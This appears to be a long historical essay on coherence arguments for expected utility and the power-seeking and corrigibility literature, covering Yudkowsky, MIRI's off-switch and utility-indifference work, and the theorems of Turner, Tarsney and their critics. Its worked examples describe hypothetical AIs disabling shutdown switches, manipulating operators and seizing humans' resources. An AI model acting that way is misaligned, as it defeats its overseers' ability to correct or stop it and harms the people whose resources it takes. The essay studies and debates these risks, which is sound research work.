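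A similar trade yields the rule for two events that both happen. The agent will buy or sell three kinds of ticket, each of which pays $1 if it wins:

- *Q*, at $0.60, wins if Q happens.
- *R given Q*, at $0.70, wins if R happens, with a refund if Q doesn't.
- *Q and R*, at $0.20, wins if both happen.

Yudkowsky leaves the general proof to the reader, but it is short. A customer can build the "Q and R" ticket out of the other two. She buys seven-tenths of a Q ticket for 0.7 × $0.60 = $0.42. If Q happens, she collects $0.70, which is the price of an "R given Q" ticket, and that pays her $1 if R happens as well. The agent therefore has two prices for the same thing, 42 cents and 20 cents. The customer can buy at the lower price and sell back at the higher one, making 22 cents whatever happens. She can't do this if the price of "Q and R" is the product of the other two prices, which is the ordinary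 rule P(Q and R) = P(Q) × P(R given Q).

This only works because the agent buys and sells at the same price. Yudkowsky admits that no sensible bookmaker does that, since anyone keen to take a bet may know something the bookmaker doesn't. He treats the bets as shorthand for a longer argument that assumes only that the agent prefers more apples to fewer. But the assumption of equal prices matters a lot. An agent might pay at most 40 cents for a dollar bet on heads or on tails, and sell either bet for at least 60 cents. Anyone who sells it both bets receives at most 80 cents and owes a dollar, and anyone who buys both pays at least $1.20 for a dollar. Nobody can make a sure profit from this agent, even though it has no single probability for heads. At 50 cents it would neither buy nor sell, and a small change in the price wouldn't alter that, so it has a gap in its preferences, which completeness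 forbids.

The last example is another version of Allais's. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of $1 million a, and that of $5 million b. Then:

- the first preference requires a > 0.9b
- the second requires 0.45b > 0.5a, and so 0.9b > a

These can't both be true. The second choice is the first with a coin flip in front of it, so the switch from Yudkowsky's 2008 post works here too. It costs the victim one or two cents, depending on the coin.

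As before, someone who looks ahead never pays the first cent. He ends up with a 50% chance of $1 million when he would have preferred a 45% chance of $5 million, but he hasn't followed a dominated strategy. To make him follow one, Yudkowsky would need a more elaborate money pump, like those Gustafsson later built.

The victim could also say that he values the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky accepts that people may value such feelings and that expected utility theory has no place for them, because the theory uses probabilities only to weight the values of outcomes. He replies that the feeling lasts a minute and the money is worth much more. Someone should take the gamble on $5 million if the extra $4 million would improve his life by more than a ninth as much as the first million. This is good advice about what to value, but it doesn't show that a man who cares about certainty loses anything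 by his own standards.

### Many theorems, one structure

Yudkowsky says in a footnote that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs. He relies on a large mathematical literature for the proofs, and estimates that he knows less than 5% of the variants it contains. He thinks the real argument for expected utility is a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald, but says he doesn't know how to turn it into a simple demonstration.

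Yudkowsky is impressed that the results agree, and compares them to spotlights that all shine on the same mathematical structure. Mathematicians have found many ways to say that an agent isn't defeating itself, and each leads to probabilities, utilities or both. Expected utility has academic rivals, but none has as many theorems supporting it. He used the spotlight comparison again in 2021, when he also suggested that people might need to do homework exercises to see the point.

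The definition in Arbital's *Coherence theorems* is that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be viewable as consistent in some way, or else it suffers some penalty. The page has a list of examples, which it labels extremely incomplete:

| Result | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Wald's complete class theorem | A set of possible worlds, a utility function, and a strategy that no other strategy dominates | The agent acts as if it began with a probability for each world and updated on evidence |
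| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Preferences that satisfy the four axioms | A utility function |
| Cox's theorem | Beliefs that don't depend on the order in which evidence arrives, and some further assumptions | Probabilities |
| Dutch book arguments | Betting odds that don't guarantee a loss | Probabilities |

No theorem on this list derives both probabilities and utilities from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone. Wald's theorem comes closest, but it takes the utility function as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem involves no penalty, so it counts as a coherence theorem only in the looser sense that Arbital also allows, in which a theorem maps a coherent agent onto a mathematical structure.

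Agreement between theorems is also less impressive if they share assumptions. Wald's theorem and von Neumann and Morgenstern's both assume completeness, and Dutch book arguments assume that the bettor has a single price for each bet. None of the three applies to an agent with gaps in its preferences. In 2023, *There are no coherence theorems* quoted several of Yudkowsky's sentences about this family of theorems as examples of a mistake.

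Readers didn't always keep his qualifications in mind. One LessWrong user, supporting the essay in the site's annual review, wrote that it shows expected utility to be "a mathematical inevitability" for anyone who refuses guaranteed losses. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who nominated it, called it the canonical reference on the subject but thought it had major problems or missing pieces. He also complained that most people who object to coherence results know only of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

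### What a human observer can predict

Even if the theorems proved everything Yudkowsky hoped, no physical agent could be perfectly coherent, because checking every belief and preference against every other takes too much computation. He gives the example of an AI that assigns a probability to a difficult mathematical claim A. Shortly afterwards, it considers a lemma B that is very helpful in proving A, and assigns a higher probability to A and B both being true. A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, and the AI received no new evidence between the two estimates, so an observer could point out an inconsistency, even though the AI never held both probabilities at the same time.

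Yudkowsky's answer is to make a claim about the person watching instead:

1. Inconsistent preferences and beliefs can lead to clear losses, like the $150 in taxi fares.
2. Whatever process makes an AI very capable will tend to remove losses that are easy to see and cheap to avoid.
3. If a human can predict an inconsistency in advance, a much more capable agent can find it too. If it is big enough for humans to care about, it is worth the agent's while to remove it.
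4. So humans shouldn't expect to be able to name, in advance, any large inconsistency in the behaviour of such an agent. They should reason about it as if it were coherent.

The second step works even if the AI has never heard of decision theory, as long as some person or process corrects the behaviour that caused a particular loss. The AI's programmers might notice the taxi bills and fix the problem. A training process that rewards good results would favour versions that stay in Berkeley. Or the AI might regret the $150 and change its own code.

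A beginner watching a chess grandmaster is in a similar position. The grandmaster will make mistakes, but would probably notice and avoid any that the beginner could predict. The beginner should therefore plan as if the grandmaster will make none, even though she can't predict the moves.

This claim is easier to defend than perfect coherence because it allows an AI to have any number of flaws that humans can't see. It also supports less, since a theorem about exact expected utility maximisers may not apply to an agent with hidden flaws, and those flaws may matter in the very situations that humans worry about. The observer also has to know what the agent counts as a loss. A man who pays for three taxi rides and ends up where he began may enjoy the rides. Shah and others developed that objection from 2018, and commenters on the essay raised related worries about resources.

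Yudkowsky listed many of the other weak points himself. If an inconsistency never causes the agent a loss, the agent has no reason to use computing power to fix it. A training process might be strong enough to produce a very capable AI yet fail to remove one kind of inconsistency, which would persist if the AI didn't remove it either. The argument might not apply to some unusual design. Something better than probability theory and expected utility might even exist undiscovered, since humans haven't been looking for very long.

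He also considered an AI that becomes powerful without being thoroughly optimised, because its builders run known algorithms with huge amounts of computing power and then stop it from modifying itself or creating other agents. Yudkowsky and alexei (Alexei Andreev, a founder of Arbital) thought this unlikely in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (2015). They thought that the practical ways to build a powerful AI already involve a lot of optimisation, and that a powerful AI would go on to optimise itself, so the builders would have to avoid both. Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability to the argument's starting premise, that an AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been through strong and general optimisation.

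On Arbital, Yudkowsky advised against basing predictions about advanced AI on the assumption that it would make some obvious, exploitable mistake. He also advised against safety plans that depend on the AI being coherent, unless they have other safeguards. He thought it might be possible to build an incoherent AI if that turned out to be safer, although the developers would have to resist the pressures of training and the AI's own attempts to improve itself.

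A coherent AI wouldn't need to contain a utility function, just as Robert doesn't need a price per life in his head. In Yudkowsky's example, you could measure all your desires in units of watching a cat chase a laser pointer for ten seconds, and never mention utility. Coherence also doesn't determine whether Robert should value the old as much as the young, and an AI with monstrous goals could pass all of Yudkowsky's tests. He doesn't argue in the essay that coherent agents will gather resources or resist control, and refers readers to other pages for the strategies that capable agents tend to share.

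### Idealised agents

In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky used the argument to explain his and his colleagues' work. He began with Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. He dismissed Asimov's laws because they aren't a utility function, "and what we need is a utility function". In *AI Alignment*, MIRI's transcript of the talk, he says that coherence justifies describing advanced agents by their utility functions, instead of by the trial-and-error learning methods that AI researchers used at the time.

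He then wrote down a utility function for a robot that fills a cauldron, with a value of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This step goes beyond the coherence argument, which concerns how an observer can describe a capable agent from outside. The argument doesn't imply that anyone wrote the utility function beforehand, or that the function is simple enough to write down. Writing one down was still a productive way to pose research problems.

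The robot can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, so it keeps pouring, for the same reason that Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps counting. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for the robot's impact on everything else:

U = 1 − impact if the cauldron is full, and −impact if it is empty

But someone has to define impact. Counting how many things an action disturbs works while the robot has a crude picture of the world. Once it learns about gravity, it realises that moving anything affects every particle the disturbance can ever reach, so all actions carry the same penalty. The robot could instead measure how far everything moves compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. But if it cured a patient's cancer, it would then have a reason to make sure the patient died anyway, because that would keep the number of deaths the same. Yudkowsky also described failed attempts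 to give the robot a safe off switch, a problem MIRI's researchers had taken up in a 2015 paper on corrigibility.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) had already set out MIRI's research programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They took their account of the danger from Omohundro and Bostrom, and wanted to understand what good reasoning is before anyone built a machine smarter than people. Their model was the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal program that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but the idea made it clear what practical chess programs were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation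 for intelligence in general.

Expected utility looks as if it already supplies one. The agent considers each available action, works out what would happen if it took it, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Soares and Fallenstein argued that this recipe leaves a great deal out:

- *The agent is part of the world.* AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, exchanges signals with its environment from outside. A real AI runs on hardware inside the environment it is trying to understand.
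- *The agent takes only one action.* If it is a deterministic program, what does it mean to ask what would happen if it did something else? Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal, although the copy is bound to make the same move.
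- *The agent doesn't know everything that follows from what it knows.* Someone can have a complete plan of a complicated machine and still not know where a ball dropped into it will come out. Standard probability theory assumes that she does. The AI with the unproved lemma has the same difficulty.
- *The agent may build a smarter one.* It can't check everything its successor will do, or the successor wouldn't be smarter. If it tries to prove that a successor with the same style of reasoning is trustworthy, it runs into Gödel's result that a consistent formal system of any real power can't prove its own consistency.

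At Stanford, Yudkowsky defended working on such questions without an actual AI to study. He asked whether his audience could write a self-modifying program that keeps its goals, given a computer that could do any finite computation instantly. If they couldn't, he argued, they didn't yet understand the problem, since computing power wasn't the obstacle.

MIRI's programme didn't depend entirely on the forecast that advanced AI will look coherent. Shannon's chess tree is helpful even though no program searches all of it, and a good theory of reasoning might likewise help people build safe systems that only roughly follow it. But the forecast was the main reason to choose expected utility maximisation as the ideal and to expect it to apply to systems that other people would build. If capable AI doesn't resemble an expected utility maximiser, MIRI's results may barely apply to it. *Contra "Strong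 Coherence"* made that complaint in 2023 and suggested that the focus on strongly coherent agents had set the field back.

By then MIRI's own researchers had spent years studying how agents that could exist differ from the ideal one. Their survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) is about agents that are part of the world they have to model, and smaller than it. Such an agent also has to reason about itself as a physical object, built from parts that can change and can work against each other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent doesn't have these problems, because their theorem assumes that its preferences are complete and consistent.

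## 2015–2025: From maximising utility to resisting shutdown and seeking power

Even if Yudkowsky was right that a very capable AI will look like an expected utility maximiser, that alone doesn't make it dangerous. Omohundro and Bostrom had given informal reasons to expect maximisers to protect themselves and gather resources. From 2015, researchers built mathematical models in which they could prove when an agent would do so, and philosophers later disputed what the proofs mean for real AI.

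### The off switch

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and a colleague (2015) began with shutdown, the crudest way of correcting a machine. They called an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. It lets people alter it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

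An expected utility maximiser might not be corrigible. Suppose an AI assigns a utility of 100 to finishing its task and 0 to being shut down. Its operators will press the off switch with probability 0.2, and disabling the switch beforehand would reduce the AI's utility by 1. Its expected utility is 80 if it leaves the switch alone and 99 if it disables it, so it would disable the switch.

- Leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80
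- Disable it: 100 − 1 = 99

So the AI disables the switch. It would do so even if the chance of the switch being pressed were only 2%, since leaving it alone would then be worth 98.

Making shutdown worth more to the AI can stop it from tampering with the switch to avoid shutdown, but too high a value makes it seek shutdown. If shutdown is worth s, leaving the switch alone is worth 80 + 0.2s, which is more than 99 only if s is above 95. Suppose the AI can also get the switch pressed, losing 1 unit of utility. That is worth s − 1, which is more than 80 + 0.2s once s exceeds 101.25. The AI would then try to cause its own shutdown, and if it couldn't reach the switch, it might do something harmful so that its operators would press it. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both results. In the example, the AI leaves the switch alone only if s is between 95 and 101.25, and this range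 shrinks towards 100 as the utility lost by tampering approaches zero.

Someone therefore has to keep the value of shutdown close to the value of the AI's task, even as the task's value changes. If the AI finds a way to make its task worth 200, a shutdown value of 100 is again far too low.

Soares and colleagues also considered adding penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the switch. They rejected this because the AI would still gain by outwitting its programmers, and would search for ways to do it that the penalties didn't cover. They compared the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Making the AI uncertain about its goal didn't satisfy them either. An AI that is supposed to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried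 to stop it drugging people.

### Compensation for shutdown

Their main proposal, *utility indifference*, builds on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, another of the authors, and matches the two values automatically. In their model, the AI takes an action a, the programmers press the button or don't, and the AI acts once more. It has a normal utility function Uₙ, and another, Uₛ, that gives high utility to shutting down safely. The combined function is

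U = Uₙ if nobody presses the button

U = Uₛ + f(a) if somebody does

where f(a) = (expected Uₙ after a if nobody presses) − (expected Uₛ after a if somebody does)

The first part of f gives the AI what it would have expected from carrying on, and the second cancels what it expects from shutdown. In the example, an AI that leaves the switch alone now expects 100 whether or not anyone presses it, while one that disables the switch gets 99. The AI also shuts down when told to, because f depends only on its earlier action and can't affect its last choice.

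Until somebody presses the button, though, this AI behaves exactly like a Uₙ-maximiser that is certain nobody ever will. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy machinery, and making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would take slightly more effort. The AI won't make that effort, even if Uₛ treats runaway machinery as a disaster, because the compensation cancels that loss too. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists a wish to preserve the switch among the method's aims, but this version does not give the AI that wish.

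It also gives the AI a reason to press its own shutdown button after bad luck. Suppose Uₙ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An AI that just watches the coin expects 5. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The AI then expects 10 if the button isn't pressed, and the compensation for a press is also worth 10, so it builds the arm. By the same reasoning, an AI that expected its operators to shut it down after very *good* news would have a reason to manipulate them.

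Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the problem in the coin example. The building site example worried them more, because an AI can't both behave exactly like an ordinary maximiser and make an extra effort to keep its off switch working. They concluded that nobody had a solution, and that one might require "abandoning the utility maximization framework entirely". In 2023 critics of the coherence argument pursued that option, using agents with gaps in their preferences.

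The LessWrong explainer *a pedagogical guide to corrigibility* stresses that these results follow directly from expected utility maximisation and need no unusual theory of agents. We can therefore learn little from them about an AI that isn't a maximiser.

### Taking resources from other people's regions

An AI could also come into conflict with people over resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled a universe made of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and some actions require particular resources. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total value.

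Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a *cheap lunch* if, like building solar panels, it returns everything the agent put in and yields something extra. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, but a cheap lunch there would let it achieve a better outcome elsewhere than it could without outside resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal plan then extracts resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, but what happens there changes its utility by at most Δ, the result still holds when the utility gained elsewhere is greater than Δ.

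They illustrated this with a universe of digits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields a unit of energy and leaves a useless X, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose people live in a region that reads 0110, and the agent cares only about another region, which reads 0000. Its best plan is to burn all four of the people's digits and use the energy to turn 0000 into 1111. An agent that cared about both regions wouldn't preserve 0110 either. It would leave at most one 0 there, with every other digit a 1 or an X.

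Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer some optimists. One had argued that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. In the model, abundance elsewhere doesn't protect anyone, because the agent takes any resources that yield more than it uses up collecting them. Others expected AIs to trade with people instead of robbing them. The model's agent trades only as long as it gains more that way than by force.

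The model assumes that the agent finds the best plan. It also treats the agent as separate from the universe it acts on, so it represents the agent's destruction only crudely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that no real system can maximise exactly, but they expected an approximate maximiser to strip a region of its resources if it could work out how.

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, found little new in this model. An agent that cares nothing for humanity will treat it badly, he argued, just as he grinds up coffee beans every morning because he cares nothing for them. He added that an AI's designers could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then bring resources into it. This reply overlooks that, in the universe of digits, a larger weight only gives the agent more reason to write 1s over whatever pattern the people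 preferred. But Thorstad is right that nothing in the model explains why a machine clever enough to overpower humanity should have such crude values. Benson-Tilsen and Soares relied on other writers for the claims that human preferences are complicated and that the agent's preferences would be independent of them.

### Counting goals

The theorems about regions depend on what the agent cares about. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* what would be best for *most* goals. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The world has a finite set of states, the agent's actions move the world from one state to another, and each state has a reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much weight later rewards get. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that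 earns the highest possible discounted total reward.

A graph smaller than theirs is enough to show the reasoning. An agent can enter a state called Off, which it can never leave, or it can keep running and then settle permanently in state A or state B. It is very patient, so only the reward in its final state matters. There are six ways of distributing the rewards 1, 2 and 3 among the states:

| Off | A | B | Best final state |
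|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six. The general argument relies on symmetry. If a distribution of rewards makes Off the best state, swapping the rewards of Off and A makes the agent prefer to keep running. This swap matches every distribution that favours shutdown with a different one that favours staying on, so those favouring shutdown can't be in the majority, whatever three numbers we start with. State B adds more cases in which staying on is best.

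In the graph that Turner and colleagues used, the agent chooses between shutdown and two rooms, each containing two states. The right-hand room offers a copy of every option in the left-hand one, plus slightly more freedom of movement. So most reward functions favour going right over going left, and either room over shutdown. They proved that at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown in the long run. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised this to at least three-quarters.

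Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state s as how well the agent can do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent can't change where it already is, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, because the agent can choose the better state.

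These results concern exactly optimal policies in a finite world where rewards attach to states. "Most" refers to rearrangements of a reward function, which may be very different from the reward functions that developers would write. The claim about shutdown also assumes that the agent is patient, because an agent that cared only about its next reward would have no use for later options.

### From coherent preferences to power

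Turner later connected these theorems to the coherence argument. If an agent's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, they still satisfy them after two outcomes, such as A and Off, swap places in its ranking. The new utility function is the old one with the same swap. So if two-thirds of the rearranged utility functions favour staying on, two-thirds of the rearranged preference orderings do too. Where the power theorems apply, learning that an agent is coherent is therefore some evidence that it will try to stay on and keep its options open.

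This was the missing step between the two halves of the argument, but it holds only for some kinds of outcome. In the small graph, the outcomes are states of the world. When outcomes are instead complete records of everything the agent does and observes, Turner found no tendency to seek power. Roughly, each action leads to an equally large tree of possible records, so relabelling the records doesn't favour any action. Knowing that the agent is coherent then doesn't help predict what it will do.

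### How much power, and over whom?

Thorstad objected that even where the theorems apply, an argument for catastrophe needs much more. Even if power helps with most goals, most agents may not pursue it, because agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Most people who do pursue money or influence stop far short of trying to control the world. The theorems about shutdown don't establish how far an AI would go in seeking power.

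He also criticised the method of counting rearrangements of values. Someone who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values would count against helping, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to harm her.

Thorstad's best objection to Turner's theorem replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. If ten such states replace Off in the small graph, the highest reward is in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve, so by the same reasoning most goals favour going there. He argues that Turner and colleagues have two replies, both awkward. They could say that a sophisticated agent would see these states as much the same and value them alike, but then their argument would rest on a view about how agents value states and no longer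 on counting alone. Or they could accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, in which case offering it to them would remove the threat.

A defender could reasonably choose the first reply. Developers want AIs to achieve things in the world, and every kind of sheep-counting is equally useless for most such goals. But this reply relies on a claim about the goals people will give to AIs, and the theorem was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

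Thorstad reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a similar conclusion in a different way, in work on what Gallow calls instrumental divergence. Gallow found that if we assume almost nothing about an AI's designers, we can expect the AI to favour keeping its options open, keeping its present goals and leaving less to chance. His list doesn't include power, and keeping options open doesn't clearly require disempowering people, since getting rid of them would also remove the options that involve dealing with them.

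### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thought the sceptics had missed a grain of truth. Instead of long-run rewards, he considered any finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Each plan the agent could follow gives it a lottery over those outcomes, and one position is more powerful than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries. He then supposed that an expected utility maximiser's utilities are random, in the sense that:

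- exchanging the labels of the outcomes makes no difference to how probable a set of utilities is
- no region of possible utility functions has probability zero
- the agent is almost certain not to value every outcome equally

If one position offers every lottery that another offers, and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first position (counting ties as coin flips). If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the position with the larger set, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Survival fits this pattern, with a little idealisation, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which it could usually have had by surviving and doing nothing.

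Gallow had warned that power is trivially useful under some definitions, such as the ability to pursue your ends without incurring costs. Tarsney replied that his results aren't tautologies, though he admitted that the first two are elementary. A more serious problem is that real choices seldom fit the simple cases these results cover, because almost every action closes off something that another would have left open. Tarsney showed that a weaker definition, which ignores which particular outcomes the agent controls, can still be used to predict the agent's choices, but he proved that no definition of this general kind can rank every pair of positions.

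His proof imagines an agent that faces ten possible outcomes and can either rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one does better by ruling that one out, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12, but an agent that wants only one outcome does better by making it more likely, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. We can't predict which option a random agent will choose without knowing more about its goals.

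The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than that, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the convergence thesis is most informative about an AI with a good chance of such power, and much less informative about an AI in a world like ours, where nobody can hope for absolute power and pursuing power usually carries great risks.

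Even absolute power need not reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises only when agents want different things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others.

### Random goals and trained systems

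None of these models includes how an AI acquires its goals. Turner and colleagues expected future work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones, and a chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), attempts this. Turner and Tadepalli suggested how the extension might apply to advanced AI, though they called this speculation. If training gives a capable agent internal goals, and different reward functions give it different ones, then most reward functions would produce agents that tend to seek power.

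Thorstad replied that the speculation needs its own argument. A system may learn to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for in training, or nothing in particular. Even if the speculation is right, "most reward functions" includes a vast number that no developer would consider.

Tarsney agreed that he had given no reason to think real AIs will have anything like random goals. An AI might also have an aversion to seeking power as such. If we knew nothing about its goals, he argued, we'd have no reason to think an aversion was more likely than an attraction, so power-seeking might still be more likely than not. But developers can try to train in an aversion, and Tarsney wasn't sure how hard it would be to do this reliably. He noted that the exact odds hardly matter if the stakes are high enough, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power is already enough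 to worry about.

He was also sceptical about the first half of the case for danger. He assumed that his agents maximise expected utility because this is standard in the field, but wrote in a footnote that he doubted Yudkowsky's argument for the assumption.

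## 2018–2020: The objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function

The theorems about shutdown and power concern agents that care about states of the world, or about outcomes they can reach by more than one route. The coherence argument does not guarantee that an AI will have such values. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, made this point in December 2018 in "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior", a post on the Alignment Forum, a research site linked to LessWrong.

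Shah accepted part of Yudkowsky's case. He liked coherence arguments, and he agreed that people shouldn't expect to spot exploitable mistakes in an agent much smarter than they are, and that they could model such an agent as an expected utility maximiser. But he argued that they could model anything else that way too, so the description gives no information about danger. He used *goal-directed* to describe behaviour that seems aimed at achieving something, and he deliberately left the category fuzzy.

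### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah's proof takes only a few lines. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action after every possible history, where a history is the record of everything the agent has observed and done so far. Take any policy at all and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h

U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

The agent's total utility is the sum of the points it earns over all steps. An agent that follows the policy earns a point at every step, which is the most it can earn, so the policy maximises utility.

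Even a robot whose motors are wired to a random number generator maximises some utility function. Suppose it twitches left, then right, then right again. A function that awards one point for left at the first step and one point each for right at the second and third gives this sequence 3 points and each of the other seven possible sequences 2 or less. If the robot had twitched right, left, right, a different function would have fitted its behaviour just as well.

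The construction had appeared in an earlier paper, and one of its authors pointed out a gap. If the policy is to twitch once and then smash the battery, following it earns 2 points. A robot that didn't smash the battery would miss a point at that step, but could stay on and earn more later. The fix is to award no points after the first departure from the policy. Shah had assumed that the agent runs forever, in which case either version works.

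Nobody can money-pump this robot. It's hard to say what exploiting it would mean, since it doesn't have preferences in the ordinary sense. Shah also described an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent that follows a table of randomly generated actions, one for each history.

A robot that *wanted* to twitch as much as possible would have reason to guard its power supply and stock up on spare motors, and Shah agreed that a superintelligent version would be a threat. The random robot also maximises expected utility, but it does neither of these things and isn't dangerous. If it breaks down tomorrow, the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns the highest utility to breaking down tomorrow.

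Shah argued that the random robot could still be intelligent, because it might contain an excellent model of the world, including knowledge of how to bring about all sorts of outcomes, that isn't connected to its motors. He wholeheartedly agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but pointed out that this is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences.

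In a later comment he said he thought von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is useful for describing choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and a full description of an agent's choices would have to cover each pair. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes is enough. If the agent also chooses between gambles on those outcomes, there are infinitely many choices to describe, and the theorem reduces the description to ten numbers. But it doesn't restrict what those numbers are, and the danger depends on which outcomes the AI ranks highest.

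Shah also imagined a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything perfectly. Such an AI would presumably be no less dangerous than one in our world. But it would never face a gamble, so most of the axioms would not apply, and the theorem would yield little more than transitivity: if the AI picks A over B and B over C, it picks A over C. Shah asked whether anyone really thought they could argue from that to human extinction.

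### What has to be added

Shah examined the assumptions behind each of the familiar dangers. Omohundro's argument for basic drives starts with a system that already has goals and introduces the utility function afterwards. Other writers had argued that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe. Shah imagined a function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. This function is slightly wrong, but the error leads only to a stubbed toe. A catastrophe requires a more specific kind of mistake, such as one about whether people care that their experiences are real.

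He made the same point about *wireheading*, in which a system seizes control of its own reward signal. An expected utility maximiser may or may not do this. Systems that maximise the total reward they receive by whatever means do it, but Daniel Dewey had argued that a system avoids the problem if it judges any change to its standards by its current standards.

The argument for danger therefore needs a premise about what the AI will value, and Shah thought there were plausible ones. An AI with an explicit utility function would probably be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to describe goals. People might also want goal-directed AIs because they are useful, a possibility Shah discussed in his next post and considered fairly likely. He thought it mattered which argument people relied on, because developers could choose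 to build a different kind of AI if the danger came from their design choices, but looking for one would be pointless if the danger followed from mathematics.

One commenter suggested that if even part of an AI is goal-directed, that part will tend to purge the rest, and the whole system will end up as Omohundro predicted. Shah thought this was roughly right but that it required an assumption about what the other parts are like. Someone else objected that chess programs had become superhuman without trying to shut down other software to free up memory.

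One reply to this used the example of a chess program. The program stores a tree of possible positions, and if the tree fills the computer's memory, the operating system may shut down another program to make room. The chess program can then search further and play better. A system that learns which ways of searching lead to wins could therefore learn to fill the memory early in the game, even if it had no information about other programs. This is resource acquisition of the kind Omohundro feared, but it depends on details of memory management that the terms "goal-directed" and "utility maximiser" would not bring to mind. The sceptic answered that a programmer could prevent it by capping the program's memory.

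### States and histories

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, developed the objection further in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to an agent's preferences at one moment, over mostly hypothetical choices, whereas Yudkowsky's claim was about observable behaviour over time. Applying the axioms to such behaviour requires a definition of "outcome", and Ngo considered two.

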